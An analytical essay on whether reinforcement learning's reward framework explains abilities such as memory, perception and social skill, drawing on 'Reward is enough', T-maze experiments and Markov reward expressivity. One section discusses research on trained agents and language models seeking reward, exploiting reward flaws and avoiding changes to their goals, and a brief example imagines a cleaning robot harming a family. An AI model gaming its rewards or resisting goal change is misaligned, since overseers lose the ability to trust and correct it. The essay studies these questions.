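# Can reinforcement learning's reward framework represent the abilities that reward maximisation is said to explain?

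## What does the claim that reward is enough say, and in what framework?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn to act well from a reward, a numerical signal that measures how well it is doing. The field took ideas from the psychology of animal learning and from operations research, and it is best known for programs that play Go, chess and video games. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) at the AI company DeepMind proposed that the field also offers an account of intelligence in general. They argued that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that people associate with intelligence can all be seen as means of maximising reward.

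"Reward is enough" uses a squirrel as its first example. The squirrel's brain receives sensations from the body and sends motor commands back, and its behaviour, according to the paper, maximises something like satiation. To keep hunger low, the squirrel presumably needs perception to identify good nuts, knowledge of what nuts are like, motor control to gather them, planning to choose where to bury them, memory to find them again, and enough social intelligence to mislead thieves about where they are. All six abilities help maximise a single reward. Yet the mathematics of reinforcement learning has no symbol for a plan or for the concept of a nut. Its basic terms are observations, actions, rewards and probabilities. Where do the squirrel's abilities appear in this framework?

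### Agents, environments and rewards

The framework divides the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. Silver and colleagues count only the decision-making entity as the agent, so even a squirrel's eyes, paws and stomach belong to the environment.

The agent and the environment interact in steps. At time *t* the agent receives an observation *O*ₜ and chooses an action *A*ₜ, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The history, *H*ₜ = *O*₁, *A*₁, …, *O*ₜ, is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action. In its general form it takes the whole history as input, and Silver and colleagues write it as *A*ₜ = α(*H*ₜ). They write the environment as *O*ₜ₊₁ = ε(*H*ₜ, *A*ₜ, ηₜ), where ηₜ is a source of randomness.

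The agent's objective is a sum of rewards over time, the return. Where the interaction has no natural end the sum can grow without limit, so theorists usually multiply each later reward by another factor of γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1:

return = *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. An optimal policy has the highest value of any policy.

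Most of the theory concerns a simpler special case, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. Its defining assumption is that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. For example, a toy model of a squirrel might have three states: at the nest, at an oak, and fed, which ends the episode.

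| State | Action | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nest | Eat scraps | Moves to "fed" | 4 |
| Nest | Travel | Moves to the oak | 0 |
| Oak | Forage | Probability ½: finds nuts, moves to "fed" | 11 |
| Oak | Forage | Probability ½: finds nothing, stays at the oak | 0 |

Let γ be 0.9. The value *v* of being at the oak must satisfy an equation that refers to itself, because half the time the squirrel ends up at the oak again, one step later:

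*v*(oak) = ½ × 11 + ½ × 0.9 × *v*(oak)

The oak is therefore worth 10. Travelling there from the nest gives no immediate reward and takes one step, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The scraps are worth only 4, so the optimal policy is to travel. If γ is 0.5 instead, the oak is worth about 7.3 and the trip about 3.7, and the squirrel does better to stay at the nest and eat the scraps. Changing only the discount factor can change the optimal policy, so the discount factor is part of the problem's definition.

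Whoever solved the equation did something that looks like planning, and used knowledge of the world, namely the probability of finding nuts. A squirrel can collect the full expected return of 9 without either, using only a two-line table ("at the nest, travel; at the oak, forage"). The probability of one half is in the description of the environment and need not appear anywhere in the agent. The same difficulty arises for every ability on the squirrel's list, because a term in the theorist's description of a task is not necessarily part of the agent that performs it.

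### Why histories are wider than states

In the 2021 paper, the agent and environment both depend on histories, rather than only on a current state as in an MDP. This difference matters when the best action depends on something in the past. A squirrel looking at a patch of leaves, for example, cannot see the nut it buried there in October. An MDP can represent this situation only if the state includes the relevant past. One can always restore the MDP form by treating the entire history as the state, but no history ever occurs twice, so the agent can't learn by revisiting a state.

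Silver and colleagues also allow the environment to change over time and to contain other agents, which the learner experiences as part of its environment. The agent has limited memory or a limited number of neurons, and the environment keeps changing while it computes. In their example, a lion attacks while the agent is still working out whether to run. A theorem about MDPs with an unbounded agent therefore covers only a small part of what the paper describes. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the simplifying assumptions common in the field may avoid difficulties that any broadly capable intelligence has to face.

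### Three claims

The slogan "reward is enough" invites a confusion between three claims, which the 2021 paper itself keeps apart.

The oldest claim, the reward hypothesis, is about goals. Richard Sutton, one of the paper's four authors and a founder of the field, put it forward in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the hypothesis was meant to organise thinking about goals, and it implicitly restricts which goals qualify. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives exact conditions on preferences under which it holds. The hypothesis does not concern perception, memory or any other ability, so it would be just as true in a world simple enough for a thermostat to collect all the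 available reward.

The second claim, the reward-is-enough hypothesis, is that the intelligence of an agent acting in an environment, and the abilities that go with it, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing this with the reward hypothesis, since theirs is about what arises implicitly from pursuing any one goal. They also distinguish it from the trivial claim that a designer can obtain almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance by rewarding each correctly identified object. They claim that object recognition will arise even when the reward is for something else, such as food or a clean kitchen.

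The older approach gives each ability its own objective, such as parsing for language, object segmentation and recognition for perception, or finding a game's equilibrium for social intelligence. Silver and colleagues claim three advantages for using reward as the single objective. It explains why an animal has an ability at all (an animal needs to tell crocodiles from logs to avoid being eaten), it covers aspects of the ability that a specialised objective leaves out, and it removes the problem of fitting separately built abilities together. Their main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, whose only reward in Go was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of the game. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had trouble combining the results, whereas AlphaZero became strong at all of them together.

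The argument depends mostly on the environment. *Reward is Enough* argues that the choice of reward matters fairly little, and gives the example of an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. In a world as complex as ours, the paper suggests, such an agent might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, and eventually found a company. It would need none of these abilities in a bare room with a pebble dispenser. Lecture slides from McGill University, also titled *Reward is Enough*, offer "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possibly better title, and concede that most environments in reinforcement learning research are not rich enough for the purpose. The paper's phrase "can be understood as" is also vague, and critics have asked whether it means anything more than that abilities are useful. Elsewhere the paper makes a firmer, testable claim that behaviour that maximises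 reward in sufficiently complex environments "must necessarily exhibit those abilities".

The third claim is a conjecture about learning, which Silver and colleagues make in a separate section. The hypothesis itself doesn't specify how a reward-maximising agent comes about; it could evolve or be programmed by hand. The conjecture is that powerful agents which learn by trial and error in complex environments will, in practice, develop sophisticated intelligence. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take. They expect the outcome to depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and its inductive biases, which are whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits its data equally well. They add that one can construct environments where learning fails. Sutton drew the same distinction between the hypothesis and learning in an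 interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), when asked why the paper had so little on how agents make models of the world: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Even if some human goals can't be expressed as a single number, the squirrel's memory may still have developed because it helps the squirrel avoid hunger. An environment may also make an ability indispensable even though no known learning algorithm can acquire it.

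### Stated, required, supplied

The question of whether reward accounts for an ability is therefore too broad, and three narrower questions can replace it. An ability is *stated* if the formalism contains an object that stands for it. It is *required* in an environment if no agent without it can come close to the maximum return there. It is *supplied* if learning from reward produces it. The stronger reading of the reward-is-enough hypothesis is that abilities are required, while the conjecture about trial and error is that they are supplied.

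Most of the abilities in dispute are general. A world model is information in an agent that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. In Sutton's version, it takes a state and a way of behaving and gives the resulting state. Abstraction is forming a more concise description of the environment, in the simplest case by treating several states as one. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, regards it as essential to exploring, learning from delayed feedback and coping with new experience. Generalisation is performing well in situations that differ from those the agent has met. Memory is easier to represent than any of these, because the framework already includes the history.

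The standard test of memory is a T-shaped maze. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses a version called the passive T-maze, in which the agent sees at the first step which of two goals holds the reward. It then walks down a long corridor, where the cue does not reappear, and must choose which way to turn at the junction. Reaching the right goal gives a reward of 1, and the agent receives a small penalty for each step on which it is behind schedule. An agent that remembers the cue gets 1.0, while one that acts only on its current observation can do no better than guess at the junction, for an expected reward of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

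Whether the formalism represents memory depends on which version one uses. The history-based version does. Ni and colleagues define a policy's memory length as the smallest number of recent observations that determines its choice of action. In the passive T-maze, the optimal policy's memory length equals the length of the whole episode. If the same maze is described as an MDP whose state is the pair "position, cue", the optimal policy needs only the current state, and its memory length drops to one. The agent no longer has to remember the cue because the modeller has included it in the state.

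The gap between 1.0 and 0.5 shows that memory is required, whatever the learning algorithm. Ni and colleagues prove that the memory an optimal policy needs is never longer than the history on which rewards and next observations depend, but it can be much shorter. In a variant of the game Catch where rewards arrive only at the end, the final reward depends on the whole episode, but an optimal player needs only the current screen to choose each action.

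An agent may not need to carry its memory of the cue internally. In a roomier maze, it could hug the left wall after one cue and the right wall after the other, then use its position at the junction to tell which cue it had seen. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) prevents this in its T-maze by holding the player back for a while after the cue and then moving it to the centre of the maze. The passive T-maze also prevents it, because a single wasted step puts the goal out of reach. Other environments do let agents use information stored outside them. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some particular other observation came earlier, as a folded page shows that someone was reading. They prove that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without losing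 information about what comes next. They then trained simple agents to find a goal on a grid. With a path visible on the ground, an agent with 16 adjustable weights per action collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. That path was the shortest route to the goal, so it guided the agent as much as it recorded the past. Their theorem still supports the qualification that high reward in the T-maze requires information about the cue to reach the junction, but requires the agent to carry it internally only if the maze blocks every way of storing it outside the agent.

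Whether training on reward produces memory depends on the learner. Ni and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on the passive T-maze with the same algorithm and rewards. An LSTM is a recurrent network that updates an internal summary at each step, while a transformer can look back over the stored sequence. The transformer agents solved mazes that needed a memory of up to 1,500 steps. The LSTM agents began to fail at 250 steps, and their scores fell below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

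*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) found that an LSTM agent outperformed a transformer agent in a T-maze with a single corridor of 5 or 10 steps. The LSTM turned the right way every time, while an agent without memory did so half the time, as expected by chance. The transformer, which was of a different design, scored 0.50 and 0.43, no better than the agent without memory, although the whole episode fitted within its context. The researchers suspect that this design is unstable when rewards are rare. On another simple memory task with more frequent rewards, it succeeded every time, while the LSTM succeeded about half the time. The two studies differ in algorithm, reward schedule and corridor length, so they do not settle which network is better. They do show that an agent with the capacity for memory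 may not learn to remember, even when remembering would earn it more reward.

A small change to the maze shows even more clearly that a reward can require an ability without producing it. Ni and colleagues moved the cue one step to the left of the starting point, so the agent has to go and look at it before heading down the corridor. The best policy still earns 1.0 and still needs memory, but the first step to the left now brings no benefit until the end of the episode. At a length of 250 steps both kinds of agent failed, including the transformers that had coped with 1,500 steps when the cue was visible from the start. They could remember and they did reach the junction, but they had not learned that a detour at the first step decides a reward 250 steps later.

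## Does explaining an ability by reward say more than that the ability is useful?

In the T-maze, memory raises the best expected score from 0.5 to 1.0, so a reward maximiser has enough reason to remember the cue. Silver and colleagues reason in the same way about perception, language and social intelligence, but they don't measure how much these abilities raise the score. They argue that no agent can collect high reward in a rich environment without these abilities. A good agent does collect high reward, so it must have them. The second premise is true by definition, because they call an agent good if it does well at maximising reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". The argument therefore depends on the first premise, which can look like little more than saying that the abilities are useful.

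### What reward adds to usefulness

A reward-based account can at least predict how good an animal's ability should be and which mistakes the animal should make. Silver and colleagues point out that the harm from mistaking a crocodile for a log depends on whether the animal is walking or swimming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fleeing uses 1 unit of energy, and that staying near a crocodile loses a swimmer 100 units but a walker, who can still run, only 5. The swimmer should flee whenever the chance of a crocodile is above 1 in 100, and the walker only when it is above 1 in 5. A classifier trained only to minimise mistakes would answer "crocodile" whenever the chance was above 1 in 2, whether the animal was walking or swimming.

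A single reward is also supposed to explain how abilities fit together. Turning to check for a predator takes time and energy that the animal could use for eating. If perception and foraging have separate objectives, something else has to determine how much of one to give up for the other, whereas a single reward already sets that trade-off.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that there is any such rate. One of his examples is a sense organ that sends the same signal to the brain *N* times to guard against errors. Each repetition multiplies the chance of an error by a fraction *f* but adds to the cost of transmission, so the net benefit is proportional to

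−α*f*ᴺ − β*N*

where α is the cost of an error and β the cost of one transmission. With *f* = 0.1 and β = 1, the best number of transmissions is three if an error costs 1,000, and one if it costs 10. Glukhov argues that there is no objective way to measure errors and transmissions in the same units, so whoever picks α and β has written a specialised objective after all. For a robot this is often true. For an animal the objection is weaker, because missed meals and firing neurons draw on the same store of energy, at rates that nobody has to choose.

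### Is the explanation circular?

Roitblat's more basic complaint, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, is that Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence by reward maximisation. He compares them to the character in Molière who explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

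The charge is fair against the claim about general intelligence, which Silver and colleagues define as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly. If getting high reward in some world requires achieving many different subgoals, an agent that gets it has general intelligence almost by definition. The definition of memory, by contrast, does not mention reward, and one can work out whether memory raises the best possible return on a given task. It does in the T-maze, but not in the game of Catch, where the best player needs only the current screen.

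The explanation can also be empty if we choose the reward after seeing the behaviour. If we record everything a squirrel does, then set the reward to 1 whenever it does what the record shows and 0 otherwise, its behaviour is optimal, however foolish. We can do this for any behaviour, so saying that a behaviour maximises reward rules nothing out when the reward is chosen this way.

Silver and colleagues concede this but answer that their hypothesis is about rewards that nobody chose to fit the ability. A squirrel that maximised its survival time or its number of offspring would have to see, move and handle nuts, as would one that minimised its hunger. The pebble collector is their most extreme case, since its reward seems to have nothing to do with intelligence. Besides understanding tides and recruiting helpers, it might have to recognise pebbles, find its way to beaches, use vehicles, and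 eventually quarry stone and invent machinery to make pebbles.

Under this answer, the hypothesis has content because it could be false. If both goals in the T-maze gave a reward of 1, an agent would gain nothing from memory. An agent rewarded for pressing a button within its reach would need hardly any abilities, even in a world as complicated as ours, unless someone tried to take the button away. So the claim must be that *most* practical rewards lead to the same abilities when the environment is rich enough. Silver and colleagues support it with examples and say only that the path to intelligence "may" be robust to the choice of reward.

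Some of the examples are weak, because an agent may find a way to maximise its reward without the ability. Silver and colleagues also describe a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness. It supposedly needs language to predict mess from what people say, and social intelligence to encourage children to make less of it. Glukhov points out that it could also keep the kitchen clean by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. That robot would still have to see and move, but it would not need social intelligence. The pebble collector might likewise automate its quarry and never have to persuade anyone. Perception and movement seem hard to avoid in almost any physical task, but whether an agent needs language and social skill depends much more on which shortcuts are available.

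### How much of the explaining does the environment do?

If many rewards lead to the same abilities, the choice of reward explains little about which abilities an agent has. Moving the pebble collector to a bare room would make most of its abilities useless, but according to Silver and colleagues, rewarding it for something else in the same world would not. Some reward is necessary, since without one no ability would bring more reward than another, but the differences between agents come largely from their surroundings. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call the field's habit of modelling environments rather than agents the "environment spotlight", and the pebble argument is a good example of it.

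Silver and colleagues also count the interface as part of the environment, meaning the observations an agent can receive and the actions it can take. Roitblat's second charge is that the interface and the design of the learner already contain much of the intelligence that the theory credits to reward. He takes the idea from Lachter and Bever, who examined a 1980s neural network that learned the past tense of English verbs. They showed that its designers had encoded the sounds of words in a form that already contained the information the network needed. Roitblat finds similar help in AlphaZero, whose designers gave it the rules, a format for positions and moves, and a way to search ahead. He argues that reward can only select among actions that are already available, so a mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat.

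A reader's comment under Roitblat's article contains a good reply. The DeepMind group and the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whom Roitblat also criticises, both assume that brains have inborn learning mechanisms, shaped by survival and reproduction, and so don't start out blank. Silver and colleagues give the example of a newborn gazelle, which may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. High reward then requires innate knowledge, which evolution or a designer has to provide. Roitblat's charge therefore doesn't affect the claim that high reward requires certain abilities. It does weaken the conjecture that learning from reward will produce them, because the designers' choices account for an unknown share of every successful program's abilities.

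Roitblat also borrows a warning from the evolutionary biologists Gould and Lewontin. The triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice are finely decorated, but they exist because arches leave gaps, and the decoration came later. An ability may likewise be a by-product, so showing that it increases reward is not enough to show that it arose for that reason. If we could show that the ability is strictly necessary for high reward, we would know that any successful agent must have it, but not how the agent acquired it.

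### Why an ability pays and how it works

Explaining an ability by reward also would not show how the ability works. In a maze with wide corridors, an agent that stores the cue internally can earn the same reward as one that stays near a particular wall depending on the cue. The reward explains why both agents carry the information to the junction, but finding out how they do it requires examining the agents themselves.

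For this reason Glukhov likens the hypothesis to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by an organism's history of stimuli, responses and reinforcement. These correspond closely to states, actions and rewards in reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues anticipated the comparison and argued that reinforcement learning, unlike behaviourism, lets the agent build and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that even radical behaviourists allowed for internal states but held that an organism's genetic and environmental history matters more.

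The comparison is unfair to reinforcement learning as a research field, but closer to the truth about the hypothesis. Reinforcement learning researchers spend much of their time on what goes on inside agents, and these internals affect what an agent can do. In the T-maze, transformer agents remembered the cue for far longer than LSTM agents trained in the same way. But Silver and colleagues call their hypothesis "agnostic to the nature of the agent", so they explain behaviour by environment and reward without specifying what happens inside the agent.

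Glukhov's other comparison is with *Homo economicus*, the economists' model of a person who always maximises wealth. He argues that a typical innovator can expect a negligible reward or a slight loss, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society, and that many criminals would earn more over a lifetime in legal work. The model can account for the innovator if a sense of calling is added to the reward, but this again fits the reward to the behaviour.

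Silver and colleagues could reply that people may be poor maximisers, or may be maximising something other than money, and that their hypothesis is a conditional claim about agents that maximise *well*, which unsuccessful criminals don't refute. But if they reply this way, the hypothesis can explain human abilities only if there is independent evidence of what the human reward is. Glukhov also cites models of stock exchanges in which "zero-intelligence" traders produce believable market behaviour. In these models the rules of trading, which belong to the environment, account for patterns that an observer might have attributed to clever traders.

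### An ability that is not on the list

Silver and colleagues discuss knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation and imitation before they turn to general intelligence. Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, reads this as an induction from a list and proposes adding the ability to design reinforcement learning agents, which the list leaves out. People can design such agents, so a general intelligence should be able to as well. Is there an environment that rewards this ability?

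Alexander sketches one such environment, which shows the agent a random number *k* and gives it exactly *k* keystrokes to write the program of a second agent, its "child", together with a proof that the program really is an agent. If the child and proof are valid, the environment measures how good the child is and gives the parent that score as its reward. Otherwise the reward is −1. The environment then draws a new *k* and starts again.

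The number of keystrokes is fixed to stop the parent from writing many trivial children. If a child worth 1 took 10 keystrokes and a child worth 2 took 100, a parent free to choose would use 100 keystrokes to write ten of the first kind and earn 10 instead of 2. The proof is needed because no general procedure can determine from a program's code whether it is an agent.

The difficult part is measuring intelligence. The best-known candidate, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, is not computable, although Legg and Veness have described a computable approximation. Alexander complains that Silver and colleagues offer no measure, which makes it hard to know what they mean by "sufficiently powerful" agents. Rewarding something else that seems to require agent design might not avoid the need for a measure, because a smart agent might find a way round the design step, much as the kitchen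 robot might find a way round tact. Rewarding the agent for typing out one particular program wouldn't work either, since that would teach it to copy rather than to design.

I think Alexander's criticism damages the list more than the general argument. Silver and colleagues also argue that if an agent can keep improving its reward, any ability that its environment repeatedly requires must eventually appear in its behaviour. This argument would cover agent design as well as chess. They still have to show that some realistic environment requires agent design, and that an agent would learn to do it.

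Systems from 2025 and 2026 that design learning algorithms are only partial evidence on the second point if they are built on language models. A language model first learns from human writing, which includes the standard algorithms and explanations of why they work. A good design from such a model is evidence that a machine can have the ability, but we can't tell from it how much of the ability came from reward. A cleaner test would use Alexander's environment and an agent that had not been trained on any papers on the subject.

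### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained with reward usually will not have reward as its goal. In the algorithms he considers, training uses reward to adjust the agent's network so that actions that led to reward become more likely in similar situations. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever computations led to that result, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. When the robot later finds out about the button, Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize it, because training has never strengthened thoughts about pressing buttons. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward.

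Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get high reward, it selects just as strongly for whatever always goes along with reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally. He adds that theorems guaranteeing convergence to an optimal policy don't settle the matter, because they depend on the agent trying every action at least once, which would soon destroy any real agent.

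Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on Turner's post. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, and training will favour that policy over time. The two policies earn the same only if the reward matches the task perfectly, which he considers an extremely strong condition. Steve Byrnes replied that early training might leave an agent wanting the task, the reward or both. An agent that already wants the task, and understands its situation, might then avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

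Turner later specified that his post was about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. A contributor to the online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* argues that Turner's claim fails even for these methods. In a choice between two levers where only the left one gives a reward, a simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the experimenter swaps the rewards. A recurrent network can be trained in the same way, except that it sees its past rewards and the levers are swapped from time to time. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then changes over, although its weights are frozen. Training has produced a second learning algorithm inside the network that responds to reward.

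The example shows that a simple training rule can produce an agent that keeps track of reward. It doesn't show that the agent would pass Turner's test, because the agent's task is to find the lever that gives reward, so it never has to choose between doing the task and getting reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them in language models. They trained models on invented documents that gave conflicting accounts of what the grader rewards, for example completing the task or being honest, and found that the models' behaviour followed these accounts. The effect was much stronger in a later version of one model than in an earlier version. Training another model to exploit flaws in its rewards increased the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33% to 86%.

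These results are evidence against a general claim that trained agents will not seek reward. However, language models are unusual because they learn from text about graders and rewards before they receive any reward. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that when he wrote his post, he had not understood that this would make thoughts about reward possible early in training.

The variety of tasks may matter too. Turner suggested that in a broad curriculum, every task could strengthen thoughts about reward, whereas only maze tasks would strengthen a skill specific to mazes. In a toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough diversity in training likewise makes reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it is at the start. If real training works like this, the rich environments that are supposed to produce intelligence are also the ones most likely to produce agents that seek reward for its own sake.

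High reward requires the same abilities whichever side is right. A robot that cares only about clean streets has to recognise rubbish just as well as one that cares only about the button. But the meaning of "the ability serves reward" depends on which side is right. If Turner is right about the robot, the phrase means that training strengthened the ability because it led to reward, just as evolution favoured eyes because they helped animals reproduce. We can't infer from this what the robot uses the ability for.

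### Reward as evidence

In the textbook theory, reward is both the signal that corrects an agent's estimates of value and the thing those estimates are about. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) separates these two roles for people and animals. Simple inborn signals, triggered by food, sex or injury, seem right for the first role. But if they were also the goal, science and love would only be ways to trigger them, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that triggered them directly. If reward is instead identified with a person's acquired goals, such as proving a theorem, it is hard to explain how anyone acquires those goals, because learning them would already require a target.

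De Font-Reaulx proposes that the signal is evidence of something else, which he calls basic value, much as the light on the retina is evidence of how far away an object is. The learning rule can stay the same. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method, an agent that moves from state *s* to state *s*′ and receives reward *r* computes the error

δ = *r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

and, in the simplest version, adds it to its estimate *V*(*s*). Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, with *r* = 1 and all estimates at 0. The error is 1, so the value of the sound rises to 1. The calculation is the same whether *r* is what the mouse is after or only an indication of it.

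De Font-Reaulx adds to the MDP a hidden parameter θ that fixes the basic value of each transition. The agent learns about these values only through a signal. In the simple case where it keeps a separate estimate for every state, the estimates still converge to the right values if the signal is correct on average. They do not if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if it tracks sugar rather than healthy eating, which is what matters. The standard MDP is the special case in which the signal always matches the basic value.

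Under the theory, an agent can change its mind without receiving new reward. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even before tasting it. An agent also has a reason under the theory not to press the reward button, because pressing it would only produce false evidence.

Basic value is harder to identify. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as a number that drives motivation in proportion to its size, and he allows that someone could optimise for holiness even if nothing in the world is holy. An observer who saw only the behaviour could therefore fit a basic value to it as easily as a reward. Brain research provides better evidence about the signal. De Font-Reaulx cites 1997 work by Schultz, Dayan and Montague that linked the activity of dopamine neurons to the error δ. No comparable measurement identifies the target, and the theory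 still assumes, as the textbook does, that a single number can represent it.

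## Which goals can a reward function express?

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues examined mathematically whether a single number at each step can represent every goal an agent might have. Two of the seven authors, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, also co-wrote "Reward is enough". In the study's setup, a designer has a task in mind and a learning agent maximises whatever reward it receives. The question is whether the designer can always find a reward function that conveys the task.

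Which goals a reward function can express depends on what counts as a task. Abel and colleagues think that specifying only the best policy is not enough to define a task, because it leaves out how bad the other policies are. In a grid with a goal and a fire, a robot that never leaves its starting square has failed, but not as badly as one that walks into the fire. They therefore let the designer define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The set of acceptable policies is the simplest of the three, and it is enough to show the difficulty of expressing tasks with reward functions.

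A policy here is a fixed rule that gives one action for each state. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. A Markov reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy has a higher value from the starting state than every unacceptable one.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

Suppose a delivery robot passes two doors, always in the same order, and can keep left or right at each. The designer wants it to keep to the same side both times, but doesn't mind which side. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for keeping left and right at the first door, and *c* and *d* the rewards for left and right at the second, with any discount already applied.

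| First door | Second door | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | *a* + *c* |
| Right | Right | Yes | *b* + *d* |
| Left | Right | No | *a* + *d* |
| Right | Left | No | *b* + *c* |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, their total would be higher too, so no choice of rewards works. For example, raising *c* to encourage left–left raises the value of right–left by the same amount.

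Abel and colleagues prove the same result for the opposite case, in which the agent must take a different action in each of two states. They show that changing the discount factor, or where the actions lead, does not help. Their proofs also contain a more general reason, which is that under any reward function, one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, with every change an improvement. So if the acceptable policies are to outscore all the others, it must be possible to get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. Left–left and right–right differ at both doors, and changing the action at either door first gives an unacceptable policy.

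Adding memory to the state solves the problem. The designer splits "second door" into two states, "second door after keeping left" and "second door after keeping right". The reward is 1 for keeping left in the first of these states or right in the other, and 0 for everything else. A robot now gets 1 only if it keeps to the same side at both doors. The reward is Markov again because the current state records which side the robot kept to at the first door.

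This method works for many tasks that depend on the past. *Rewarding Behaviors*, a paper from the 1990s, gives an algorithm that converts a decision process with history-dependent rewards, written in a suitable logical form, into an equivalent MDP. A more recent version uses a reward machine, a small automaton that changes state as the agent completes parts of the task. In an example from *Neural Reward Machines* (2024), an agent on a grid sees an image of its position, which shows the item it is standing on but not the ones it has already visited. The automaton tracks the visits, and combining its state with the agent's position makes the task Markov.

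Remembering one choice between left and right doubles the number of states at the second door, and remembering ten such choices would multiply it by 1,024. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards, since a reward that can depend on the whole history may be impractical to learn from.

### How common are such tasks?

The 2021 theorem is that, for each of the three kinds of task, at least one environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward function can express. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate the theorem as holding in *any* finite environment. Taken literally, this stronger claim is false, because in an environment with a single state, a designer can express every set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the rest. Abel and colleagues suspected in 2021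 that inexpressible tasks exist whenever there are at least two states and two actions, but they did not state this as a theorem.

Their experiments suggest that such tasks are not rare. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, mostly for environments with four states and three actions, and checked how many a Markov reward could express. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. But a random set is not much like a task people would want done, so the experiments don't show how often real designers would run into the problem.

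Whether a reward function can express a goal also depends on whether the designer requires all acceptable policies to have equal value. Suppose the robot only has to keep left at least once. A reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, without discounting, gives left–left a value of 2, the two mixed policies 1 each, and right–right 0, so every acceptable policy beats the unacceptable one. But no Markov reward can make the three acceptable policies equal and still better than right–right. If left–left ties with left–right, then *c* = *d*, and if it ties with right–left, then *a* = *b*. With both ties, right–right has the same value as the other three.

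A designer who knows the environment can find out whether any reward function expresses a given task. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards for each state and action, where the weights depend on how often and how soon the policy reaches them. Requiring one policy to have a higher value than another therefore puts a linear inequality on the unknown rewards. Linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. However, Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them.

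### Five conditions on a preference

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference ranking over histories, rather than over policies. The ranking also covers lotteries between histories, because actions often have uncertain results. They prove that a Markov reward captures such a ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical theory of rational choice.

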